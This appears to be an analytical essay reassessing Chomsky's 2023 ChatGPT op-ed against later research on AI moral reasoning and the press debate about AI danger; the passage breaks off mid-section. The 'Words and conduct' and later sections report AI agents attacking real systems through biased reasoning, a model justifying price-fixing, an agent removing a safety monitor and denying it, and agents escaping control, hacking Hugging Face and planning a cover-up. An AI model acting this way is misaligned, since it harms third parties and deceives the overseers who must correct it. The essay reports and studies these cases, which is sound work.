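Early tests asked people to compare moral answers from models and humans. Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4. Without knowing that any came from an AI, participants rated GPT-4's explanations as better on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. After learning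 that an AI had written one of each pair, participants identified it more often than chance, possibly because it was the better one.

The human writers in that study were not experts. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on readers' dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

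These results count against the idea that a chatbot can only produce bland summaries of moral debates, but public ratings measure how convincing an answer is. Models are trained to write answers that people like, so a smooth answer that leaves out the most important consideration could easily get a higher rating than a blunt one that includes it.

*MoReBench* (2025) tried to grade the reasoning itself. It uses 1,000 dilemmas, some about everyday life and some about an AI acting on its own. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma and weighted each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3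 (critically harmful). A second expert reviewed every list.

The criteria don't require a particular conclusion. To check this, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite answers to 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets got nearly the same average score. They then used an AI model to grade the steps that 14 reasoning models wrote out. The table below gives the share of criteria the models satisfied.

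| What the criteria check | Average of 14 models | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 32.1% | 69.0% |
| Clear, supported reasoning | 53.6% | 59.6% | 48.4% | 33.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% | 51.5% | 43.3% | 26.9% | 64.7% |
| Helping the person decide | 50.1% | 67.6% | 32.3% | 29.4% | 63.1% |
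| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% | 84.6% | 82.5% | 79.7% | 84.2% |

The models were much better at avoiding harm than at weighing considerations against each other, the skill that most resembles moral thinking as the op-ed describes it. Claude scored low on helping people decide. The researchers found that its reasoning often surveyed the considerations in a detached way and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. In one case, it noted only that it should give a balanced analysis using several ethical frameworks. Two years after the op-ed, a leading model could still produce the sort of answer that annoyed Watumull in the Mars conversation.

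But the scores are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. The experts' best essays, of about 500 words, averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 on the weighted score, where a perfect answer gets 1. Even a good human answer misses many points on a list of 20 or more. Longer reasoning also has more chances to mention each point, which may be why small models often beat larger ones from the same company. The researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning for models such as GPT-5, but had the full text for Qwen3.

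A model's MoReBench score had almost no relation to its results in mathematics or programming. The correlations with four well-known tests ranged from −0.25 to 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The models that did best in mathematics weren't the best at moral reasoning, or at least at writing out reasoning that scores well. This fits the worry that training with checked answers helps most where a program can check them.

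*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, a reply from June 2026, uses the same data to reach a more favourable conclusion. It points out that the experts had listed everything a good answer should include, while the models had only answered the question. When the researchers asked models to write lists of criteria too, these matched the experts' lists better than the models' ordinary answers had. The lists often differed because a moral problem has far more relevant features than any list can hold.

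The correction is fair because someone who asks whether to eat a bad dinner doesn't want 23 considerations. The result shows that the models know what matters in a dilemma. It is weaker evidence about whether they can weigh those things and reach a decision, because listing criteria may not involve either.

A smaller set of 150 dilemmas comes closest to testing the op-ed's claim that ChatGPT lacks "a capacity to reason from moral principles". Here the researchers named a moral theory and graded whether a model could reason from it. The models averaged 65.9% on Kant's ethics, which judges an act by whether everyone could follow the rule behind it, and 64.8% on Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges it by the total happiness that results. They did worse on Aristotle's ethics of character (58.0%) and on Gauthier's theory that moral rules are those self-interested people would agree to (56.7%).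 On each of these last two, the models' scores ranged from under 30% to over 70%.

Someone who couldn't reason from a principle couldn't do this in partly new dilemmas. The uneven results do suggest that the models' performance depends on how often a theory appears in their training text, though a philosophy student would probably also find Kant and Bentham easier than Gauthier.

### Imitation and moral competence

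A critic can accept all these scores and still say that the models are imitating moral reasoning. Researchers who take this view distinguish moral performance, giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving them for the right reasons. (Chomsky uses "competence" differently, to mean a system of knowledge.) *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) credits Haas and colleagues with naming the "facsimile problem," the danger that a model may copy the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath.

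There is some evidence for this. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the moral explanations of 13 models using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. In Kohlberg's scheme, young children appeal to punishment and reward, most adults to law and other people's expectations, and a minority to general principles such as justice and rights. Nearly all the models' explanations appealed to general principles, regardless of the model's size or the wording of the prompt. Some models chose actions that didn't match the reasons they gave.

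A model that appeals only to justice and universal rights, even on minor matters, may have just learned a way of talking, which the researchers call "moral ventriloquism". High-minded language isn't a fault by itself, because a model trained on a lot of philosophy may have good arguments available. A mismatch between the model's reasons and its choices is more serious. The researchers suggest testing for this with dilemmas in which the nobler-sounding answer goes with the wrong action. A model that follows its reasons would still choose the right action, while one that has only learned the style would not.

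*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes two other ways to test moral reasoning. Kilov and colleagues compare models with ethicists on finding the relevant features of a case, weighing them and combining them. Another method tests whether a model's justification survives criticism. The paper itself proposes testing, without a human standard, for structural conditions that any coherent set of values would have to meet, before anyone decides which values the model should have. This avoids a problem the other tests face because ethicists disagree with each other.

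Some critics define moral competence more strictly than the op-ed does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. No written test could show that a model meets that definition, since any answer could come from a system that didn't care. The op-ed says moral thinking means constraining creativity with ethical principles and criticising those principles, and a test can check for both.

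The op-ed's claim of an "absence of a capacity to reason from moral principles" is *refuted* if it is about what models can write. Models can argue from a named principle to a conclusion about a case, and readers have preferred their advice to a professional's. On the in-principle reading, the claim is *contested*. People who study moral competence disagree about what it requires, and critics can cite evidence of mismatched reasons as well as a definition.

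### Consistency

The op-ed also says that such programs may endorse "ethical and unethical decisions alike". Anyone who reasons from principles should give the same advice when only the wording of a question changes. Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (PNAS, 2025). They gave the same dilemmas to models and to several hundred Americans.

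People tend to judge harm caused by doing something as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was phrased differently.

An invented case shows how the biases differ. A nurse notices that a grieving colleague keeps making medication errors. Reporting the colleague would protect patients, but she might lose her job. In the first version, nothing happens unless the nurse files a report. In the second, an automatic system has already prepared a report and will submit it on Friday unless the nurse withdraws it.

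| Version | Question | Answer from omission bias | Answer from "no" bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report unless the nurse acts | Should I report her? | No | No |
| No report unless the nurse acts | Should I keep quiet? | Yes | No |
| Report goes in unless the nurse acts | Should I withdraw it? | No | No |
| Report goes in unless the nurse acts | Should I let it go in? | Yes | No |

An adviser with only omission bias would advise keeping the colleague's secret in the first version and letting the report go in on Friday in the second, although the stakes for her and the patients are the same. An adviser with only the "no" bias would tell the nurse to stay silent or speak up depending on the question's wording. The first question alone couldn't distinguish either bias from a sincere belief that one shouldn't report colleagues.

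Some philosophers would defend a moral difference between acting and not acting, so omission bias isn't clearly an error. The "no" bias has no such defence. It is what you'd expect from a system that responds to the form of a question, and it supports the op-ed's view that something other than principles determined the answers.

Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns a predictor into a chatbot, and found that the biases probably came from that training. This is less helpful to the op-ed, which blames the design of machine learning, because these faults seem to come from a later stage that companies can change. Developers who penalise harmful advice more than unhelpful advice could easily teach a model that "no" is the safe answer.

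In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models made more altruistic choices than the human participants, so their choices weren't uniformly worse than people's.

More recent findings are mixed. The 13 models in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* justified their choices in nearly the same style from one dilemma to the next, but the choices themselves were not always consistent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a further difficulty in that one model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. OpenAI's rules deliberately allow this, as the affirmative action example shows, so a test of consistency has to keep the instructions fixed and change only the wording.

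The charge that models endorse opposite decisions alike is *borne out* as a description of how the 2024 generation of models tested by Cheung and colleagues performed. It is *contested* for the leading models of late 2026, because a consistent style of argument doesn't show consistent choices. The evidence points against the stronger claim that no such program could be consistent even in principle, since the training that seems to have caused the biases is not a fixed part of the design.

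### Words and conduct

A model doesn't have to sacrifice anything to answer a written dilemma. A better test of whether moral reasoning guides a system is what it does when a moral principle conflicts with finishing a long task. AI agents, which carry out such tasks using a computer, now provide this evidence.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during security exercises. The prompts had said there was no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had left one open. The models ran without some of the safeguards that Anthropic's public versions have. Anthropic had at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often called the environment a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models were also at fault.

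Anthropic identified two problems. One was biased reasoning, in which a model read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when this could do harm. Researchers studied the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, by rerunning the model from points within the incident with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

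In another experiment, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model could evidently judge the evidence correctly, but did so less well when the correct judgement would have ended its task. It had committed itself to a goal and found reasons to continue, a pattern people will recognise from their own behaviour. This differs from the failure the op-ed described, which was that ChatGPT in 2023 declined to commit itself to anything.

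The other cases were less stark. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise permitted the attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck.

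Anthropic also mentions an older, simpler case in which a model's conduct contradicted what it had said. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing and found a justification for it, though it had earlier described the practice as unethical. No written ethics test would have revealed this, because the model would have given the right answer.

Investigators went looking for these failures, so the results are weak evidence of how often such things happen. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for an attack. It also found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, although OpenAI said in October 2026 that one of its own agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, as Constantin reports. Anthropic was assessing its own product,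 but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about interpreting the 30% figure. Anthropic also found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

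OpenAI's October 2026 rules address the same problem. Mowshowitz quotes a new firm rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task appears to be a simulation or a test. He finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects can do just as much harm. The rule makes moral sense, because a person who isn't sure whether a gun is loaded shouldn't need to find out before deciding not to fire it.

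The op-ed accused these programs of "indifference to consequences". The charge is *borne out* as a warning about how such systems can behave, and by a more serious case than a conversation about Mars. It is *refuted* as a claim about all such systems in every situation, because in the same assessment, evidence about authorisation changed what Opus 4.7 did. It is *contested* as a claim about such systems in principle. More training reduced the fault, but Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause, so nobody knows whether training can remove it.

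### Balancing creativity and constraint

The op-ed predicted that developers "will continue to struggle" to let a program produce new things while keeping it from producing objectionable ones. Developers can fail at this through over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) or harmful compliance (helping with dangerous ones).

The right response to a request often depends on the user's purpose rather than the subject. In an example from the 2025 *Model Spec*, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should treat this as a school geometry problem and answer (4/3)π, or about 4.2 cubic metres. If the user adds that they want to build the bomb and need to know how much explosive to buy, the model should refuse the same calculation. Filtering by subject, whether by blocking the word "bomb" or allowing all geometry, would get one of the two cases wrong.

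An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and that a model refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the others. It refuses 95 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones, so about two out of three refusals are mistakes, and five harmful requests still get through. A stricter model would stop some of those five but refuse more harmless requests, and a more lenient one would do the reverse. Only a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both errors.

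The op-ed treats this trade-off as a sign that the programs lack moral understanding. But pharmacists and librarians face it too, because they can't always tell what people intend. Even a model with perfect moral judgement would make some errors for the same reason.

Current models make more errors than that would explain. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' own published rules, using each company's own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. This is a minimal standard, since each company both writes the rules and trains the model. Many of the rules concern tone or helpfulness, so the figure isn't a rate of dangerous answers. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its rules, and said it was testing new ways to teach the values behind them.

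In *MoReBench*, the 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 50% of those about helping the person decide. The gap suggests that companies have put more effort into preventing harm than into teaching moral judgement. However, the harm criteria may also be easier to meet, since an answer can avoid giving bad advice by giving very little advice.

OpenAI reorganised its rules to rely somewhat less on restrictions and more on judgement. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), models need to understand human intentions and values to act well when their instructions don't cover a situation. They aren't supposed to take this too far. For example, a model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have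 obvious answers and so don't teach a model, or a reader, what to do in hard cases. If he is right, the rules are least helpful in the cases where the op-ed expected trouble.

The forecast is *borne out* if read literally, since developers are still struggling. The stronger reading, that they will fail because of how the programs are built, is *contested*. Some balance is possible, because the models that helped produce the new proofs also refuse many dangerous requests. But the security incidents show that this balance can fail badly when a model works alone for hours. The op-ed gives no standard for how reliable the balance must be.

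## What sceptics said about danger and how the press reported it

Near the start of the op-ed, Chomsky and colleagues said they feared that machine learning would "degrade our science and debase our ethics" by building a mistaken idea of language and knowledge into technology. They didn't discuss accidents, weapons, crime or a loss of human control, and they never wrote that AI is safe. But they called these programs "so little a thing" and ended by saying that people can only laugh or cry at their popularity, so a reader could easily conclude that the programs posed no threat.

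### Press coverage

The Daily Mirror drew that conclusion in a headline that called ChatGPT "nothing to fear". The phrase isn't in the op-ed, which uses the word "fear" only once, about what machine learning might do to science and ethics.

In Fortune, Bove wrote that if AI could never make rational decisions or weigh in on moral arguments, it "may remain a toy and occasional tool". This was Bove's own inference. Chomsky and his co-authors thought the programs were useful in some narrow areas, such as programming, and didn't forecast how many people would use them. AI now has more than a billion users, so Bove's forecast has failed. The article also has "the banality of evil" in its headline and warns that chatbots might spread conspiracy theories or push users into decisions that endanger themselves or others. Those warnings are compatible with the forecast, because a product can be of little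 use and still hurt people who trust it.

Boing Boing called the op-ed a fantastic essay and described it as a warning about hype, for both investors excited about robot labour and people worried about "the impending robot apocalypse or whatever". Chomsky and his co-authors do mention "injudicious investments", but the reviewer added the part about an apocalypse. The rest of the review compares ChatGPT with the reviewer's two-year-old, who learns to talk from far less language.

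The New York Times promoted the op-ed the next day in its opinion newsletter. *What Noam Chomsky really thinks about ChatGPT* (Kaminer, 2023) presented it as an argument about language and thought and did not mention danger. The newsletter also printed three readers' comments. One reader found chatbots useful and fun and couldn't understand "all the deprecation and doomsaying". Another replied to critics of the op-ed that most people have no time to work out the technology's limits, so they will trust it and companies will exploit them. The third wrote that the real problem was that people would believe ChatGPT's errors, not the errors themselves. Two of the three saw the program's weakness as a source of danger. Editors chose these comments, so they don't show what most readers thought.

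Some writers took the op-ed as a warning, or at least as a reason to ask about danger. NextDraft's *Linguisticked Off*, an item in a daily newsletter, quoted the passage about the banality of evil and little else. *Artificial Intelligence: Friend or Foe?*, an essay in the Bangladesh Post, started from the op-ed and asked whether AI was a threat to humanity. It ranked AI well behind nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, authoritarianism and new pandemics, but described it as "coming on fast". Nine months later, The Conversation's *Noam Chomsky turns 95* placed his work in the context of continuing alarm that such machines could do humanity more harm than good.

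Of these pieces, only the Mirror's headline plainly turned the op-ed into a promise of safety, though Boing Boing came close. These few articles can't show which reading was most common.

The same thing had already happened to another linguist, Emily Bender of the University of Washington, who studies how computers process language. *Media*, her list of interviews and articles, includes two headlines that give opposite impressions of her view. In June 2022 the American radio programme Here & Now called its interview with her "Don't worry about the robot revolution", and the rest of the title gave the reason that AI was nowhere near sentience. In April 2023 the German site Zeit Online chose a headline that means "We are unleashing a chaos machine". Bender's view had hardly changed in between. She thought the technology had no mind and that companies were using it recklessly, and each editor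 chose a headline that reflected only one of those beliefs.

### Chomsky's own answers

Chomsky discussed danger in both of his interviews that spring. In April, Mirfakhraie asked whether governments should regulate language models, for example to protect privacy or data security. Chomsky mentioned the petition for a moratorium on developing them and said "The threats are real enough", but he doubted there was any practical way to contain them. The best defence he could think of was education in critical thinking, the same defence people already have against malicious doctrines. This suggests he was thinking mainly of people being misled rather than machines escaping control.

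Chomsky was more specific in his May interview with Polychroniou. He called language models tools for disinformation and defamation, and thought that fake images and voices made them more threatening. He noted that the researchers who wanted a moratorium had "different concerns in mind". He also made the op-ed's fear for science more concrete, asking whether careless claims for AI were adding to a contempt for science that makers of lead, tobacco, asbestos and fossil fuels had encouraged for a century.

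Polychroniou then asked Chomsky whether AI's lack of a moral faculty made it less of a threat, and suggested that it might make it more of one. Chomsky answered that AI engineering can pose severe threats "unless carefully controlled". He said that if hospitals automated patient care, the program would make errors that human judgement would have caught, and that if governments removed people from the evaluation of missile warnings, "that would be the end of human civilization".

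He cited a "shocking historical record" for the second example without naming a case. The best known is from 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automated system might have passed that test, but it would have to pass every later one too. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each year there is a 2% chance of a false alarm that the system would act on. The chance of at least one in 50 years is

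1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Chomsky's "would be" is too certain, but his reasoning is sound. The program in his example is dangerous because it lacks judgement and controls something that requires judgement.

When Polychroniou asked whether anyone could halt development until there were safeguards, Chomsky said he suspected that "the genie is out of the bottle", because malicious people and institutions would probably evade the rules. He still thought governments should try. In the same interview, he acknowledged that future systems might match or surpass human performance.

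Chomsky's examples of danger all involve people misusing a program or giving it a decision it shouldn't make, so he can't be cited as someone who thought AI was safe or as someone who feared a machine takeover. None of this appears in the op-ed or in headlines about it.

### From "cannot think" to "cannot be dangerous"

A headline like the Mirror's depends on an argument that none of the coverage spelled out. It needs at least three premises:

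1. Language models don't think, in the sense of understanding and explaining.
2. A system that doesn't think can't do the difficult things that people do by thinking.
3. An AI could do serious harm only by doing such difficult things.

If all of these premises are true, language models can't do serious harm. Chomsky and his co-authors argued at length that the programs don't think. They gave some support to the second premise when they wrote that differences between programs and minds limit what programs can do, but they gave none to the third.

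Whether the models think is still contested. If they don't, the mathematical proofs of 2026 show that a system can do extremely difficult things without thinking. If such proofs do require thought, then the models that found them must think. The argument fails either way. Chomsky himself had rejected the link between thinking and performance, citing calculators and chess programs.

The idea that harm requires difficult achievements is weaker still, because a system can do harm by failing. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that doctors misjudge 2% of emergency patients and a program misjudges 3%. In a trial with 1,000 patients, the program makes about 10 more mistakes than the doctors would. If hospitals then use it for a million patients, it makes about 10,000 more, even though its abilities haven't changed.

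In 2023, Gary Marcus still thought language models were fairly stupid, but he distinguished intelligence from power and said that people were suddenly giving the models a lot of power. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. It adds that people who don't know the technology well are more likely to accept incorrect output.

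If that is right, a program's weakness protects people only when they know about it and act on that knowledge. People are unlikely to let a program run a hospital ward if they know it can't do the job. An op-ed that persuaded readers not to rely on ChatGPT could therefore have made them a little safer from this kind of harm, even if it also made them complacent about other kinds.

The argument has real force for one kind of danger, an AI takeover. The March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). A machine that outsmarts people has to make plans, notice obstacles and get round them. If language models couldn't do these things, they couldn't take over, however widely people used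 them. Somebody who thought in 2023 that such abilities were decades away had a good reason to worry less about a takeover.

But these abilities are still a matter of performance. A program doesn't need to have learned English as a child does to break into computers, just as a chess program doesn't need to understand chess as a grandmaster does to beat one. A defender of the inference has to show that models can't plan and act effectively in the world. Skill at proofs doesn't settle whether they can, because a proof has fixed rules and a checker.

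More direct evidence came in late July 2026, when OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, investigators found a month later that about 1,200 agents had taken part and had planned the attack, and then a cover-up, on secret message boards they had built.

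Futrelle thought the agents showed no superhuman intelligence but were well coordinated, persistent and unconstrained by ethics. They were also bad at hiding, and left tens of thousands of messages describing what they had done. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though that figure is her impression and not a measurement. Still, the agents planned together and acted on the plan, which a system without understanding couldn't do if the inference were right.

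The word "rogue" is open to dispute. Salvaggio (2026), in *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, calls 2026 the year of "rogue AI that wasn't" and is more concerned with AI as a way of concentrating power. A reader can deny that the agents had a will of their own and still accept that they broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, whose security staff would have had the same problem either way.

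Saying that AI "cannot" do something reassures people for long only if it means "never will", and the op-ed did call the defects ineradicable. A more cautious sceptic could rely on the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has argued that existential dangers won't arrive suddenly and that people will have time to change course. *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, cites this argument as a reason for calm. The Hugging Face incident partly supports Brooks because it was a visible warning. But Cotra doubts that the next warning will be so clear, since future agents could hide their actions better and companies could play down what happened.

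### The quarrel of March 2023

The researchers who criticized the op-ed in March 2023 argued about what language models could do and what this meant for linguistics, and they hardly mentioned danger.

Bender's posts appeared two days after the op-ed, and *Uncle Noam got it wrong in New York* (2023) reproduces them. She thought it a pity that the world's most famous linguist had written about ChatGPT and got it "largely wrong". She also called the debate about an innate universal grammar "completely beside the point". Marcus complained that she gave no argument for this and did not acknowledge that she agreed with Chomsky about how poorly the programs model language.

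Bender has a separate argument, which she didn't make in those posts. She holds that words get their meaning by referring to things in the world, such as coconuts or heartbreak, and that a program trained only on text has no access to those things. Somebody can accept this and reject universal grammar, or the reverse, so her complaint about the op-ed was reasonable. The Stanford linguist Christopher Manning thinks her account of meaning is too narrow. He argues that a word's meaning is a description of the contexts in which it appears, and that a language model can learn a lot about those contexts.

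Scott Aaronson, by contrast, compared people who see language models as "just a laughable fad" with those who dismissed the World Wide Web in 1993, in a passage quoted by Stephen Downes, who writes about education. Downes added that ChatGPT handled the kind of sentence that the op-ed expected it to misread.

Aaronson then turned the dismissals into a parable in *On overexcitable children*. The Wright brothers are flying over an Ohio cornfield while children run to watch. The children's parents call the aeroplane a toy, say that it only "seems-to-fly", and object that it reveals nothing about how birds fly. One commenter called this unfair to Chomsky, saying he had never denied that language models could be useful and only doubted that they could explain human language. That describes Chomsky's interviews well, but it fits the op-ed less well, since the op-ed uses the phrase "so little a thing".

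One of the parents' objections in Aaronson's parable is that aeroplanes would be useful mostly "for espionage and dropping bombs". Aaronson presents the parents as wrong about everything, but air forces were dropping bombs within about a decade of the first flight. This objection also makes sense only if the machine works, unlike the others, which depend on its being a toy. The parable mixes people who underrate a technology with people who fear it, though they can be quite different people.

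Marcus answered both critics, along with the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, in a post that also reported his email argument with Geoffrey Hinton. Sejnowski had said that people who ask a chatbot nonsense get nonsense back, because the programs "mirror the intelligence of the prompt". Marcus replied with a clear request about counting and sorting that ChatGPT had got wrong. He also pointed out that Aaronson had mistaken Chomsky for someone who had tried and failed to build AI, an error Aaronson corrected.

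Marcus scored the contest four to nil for Chomsky, which looks generous now that several of the op-ed's forecasts have failed. He conceded that the op-ed was overwritten and should probably have "warned more about the negative applications". In his account of the exchange, that is about as close as anyone came to discussing danger.

### Capability and danger as separate questions

The pause letter came out three weeks after the op-ed and called for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. The people who had disagreed about the op-ed split along different lines over the letter.

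Marcus, who had defended the op-ed's low opinion of language models, signed the open letter without changing his mind about them. He wrote in *The Open Letter Controversy* that the models were unreliable and not close to general intelligence, but could still "rip apart our social fabric" because companies were releasing them so fast and so widely. His frequent co-author Ernest Davis signed too. Two months later, Marcus declined to sign a shorter statement about the risk of extinction from AI and called that threat overblown, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He has kept these views. At an event in December 2025, he said that "you can't really align" language models, meaning that developers can't make them reliably follow human intentions, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

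In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson, who was then on leave at OpenAI working on safety, asked how people who had just been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive could now call it dangerous. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, he asked, wouldn't a smarter GPT-5 be safer?

A better version of the invented hospital program might make fewer mistakes per patient, but if many more hospitals rely on it because it has improved, the total number of mistakes can still rise. Smarter models are therefore not automatically safer or more dangerous, and a sceptic who wants to stop the next model has to say what it would make worse.

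Bender, who had criticised the op-ed, also criticised the letter. The letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which lists her, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell as authors. The name refers to a system that strings together likely words without understanding what they mean. In a joint statement, the four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* with a summary that describes the harms of AI as "real and present" and attributes them to the people and corporations that deploy it.

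Mitchell, who worked at Hugging Face, also said the letter didn't make clear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and called ignoring present harms a privilege that some people don't have (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Marcus had raised the same problem with the wording in *a temporary pause on training extra* on the day he signed, but unlike Mitchell, he thought the letter's purpose was worth supporting anyway.

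Bender was concerned about AI. *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a magazine profile of her, describes her in its subtitle as "very worried" about what will happen when people forget that a chatbot is not human. In an article published that August, she and Alex Hanna asked readers to concentrate on real harm and not on "End-of-Humanity Hype".

Bender's view of what the technology can do is harder to defend. In November 2024 she told an audience that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers (The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*). She may have meant that nothing in the training guarantees a true answer, which is correct. Taken literally, the claim was already false, since GPT-4 had scored far above chance on questions written to test understanding. But most of the harms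 she describes don't depend on this claim, since an employer can replace a worker with a chatbot whether or not the chatbot is good.

Her case against discussing extinction depends partly on the estimate and partly on the idea that attention is limited. Schneier and Sanders share many of her concerns about present harms but think a civilisation can work on more than one problem at once. They add that people who fear a future catastrophe should also object to AI that exploits people today.

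In a New Yorker essay of February 2023, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed copy that keeps the gist and loses detail. Schneier and Sanders report that he thinks fears about existential risk from AI are really fears of uncontrolled capitalism. A standard example in the literature on AI risk is a machine that is told to make paper clips and turns all of the earth's resources into them. Chiang sees this as a caricature of a start-up's business plan.

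The comparison explains why the story might occur to people in Silicon Valley, but explaining where a fear comes from doesn't show that it is mistaken. Chiang's view may even make the danger more plausible, because a company that puts profit first is likely to release a powerful system too early.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind about both AI's capability and its danger. In The Economist in June 2022, he called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless". He and a colleague had asked it when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it had given a date. A year later, in a podcast interview, he said that AI's progress terrified him and that AI might soon far surpass people. He had long thought that such machines were very far off. Hofstadter seems to have linked capability with danger, as the Mirror's headline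 did, so he grew more afraid as he came to think AI was more capable.

| | How capable are language models? | How dangerous are they? |
|---|---|---|
| Chomsky, 2023 | May surpass human performance, but can't match human competence in language | Severe threats, from errors and misuse |
| Marcus, 2023 | Unreliable, not close to general intelligence | Could badly damage society; extinction overblown |
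| Bender, 2023–24 | No understanding | Serious harm already; extinction is hype |
| Chiang, 2023 | A blurry copy of the web | The danger is companies without control |
| Hofstadter, 2022 | Clueless | Not a theme of his article |
| Hofstadter, 2023 | May soon surpass people | Terrifying |

Three years later, some sceptics hold much the same position, although the systems have changed a great deal. Gebru gave the interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) in October 2026, two days after President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed voluntary safety standards. She called the systems "faulty, unreliable" and said executives were marketing them as superintelligent. In her view, talk of existential risk helps the companies avoid liability under existing laws and get rules that suit them.

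Companies do have that incentive, and it is reasonable to be suspicious of voluntary standards. But marketing explains warnings less well when they come from employees who give up their jobs. Futrelle describes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon could be wrong, but he was not selling the product. Gebru plays down the danger, but systems can be as faulty as she describes and still be dangerous, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also faulty and unreliable.

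## Whether dismissals changed public opinion about AI danger

There is no good evidence that the op-ed, or similar dismissals, made the public less worried about AI. Researchers have hardly looked for such an effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

An experiment would be the best way to test whether dismissals change public opinion about AI danger. Researchers could randomly assign half of a large group to read a passage arguing that language models only predict text and cannot think, and the other half to read something unrelated. They would then ask everyone how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. If the two halves gave clearly different answers, the passage would be the likely reason.

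The next best evidence would be a survey that questioned the same people before and after March 2023 and compared readers of the op-ed with everyone else:

effect = change among readers − change among non-readers

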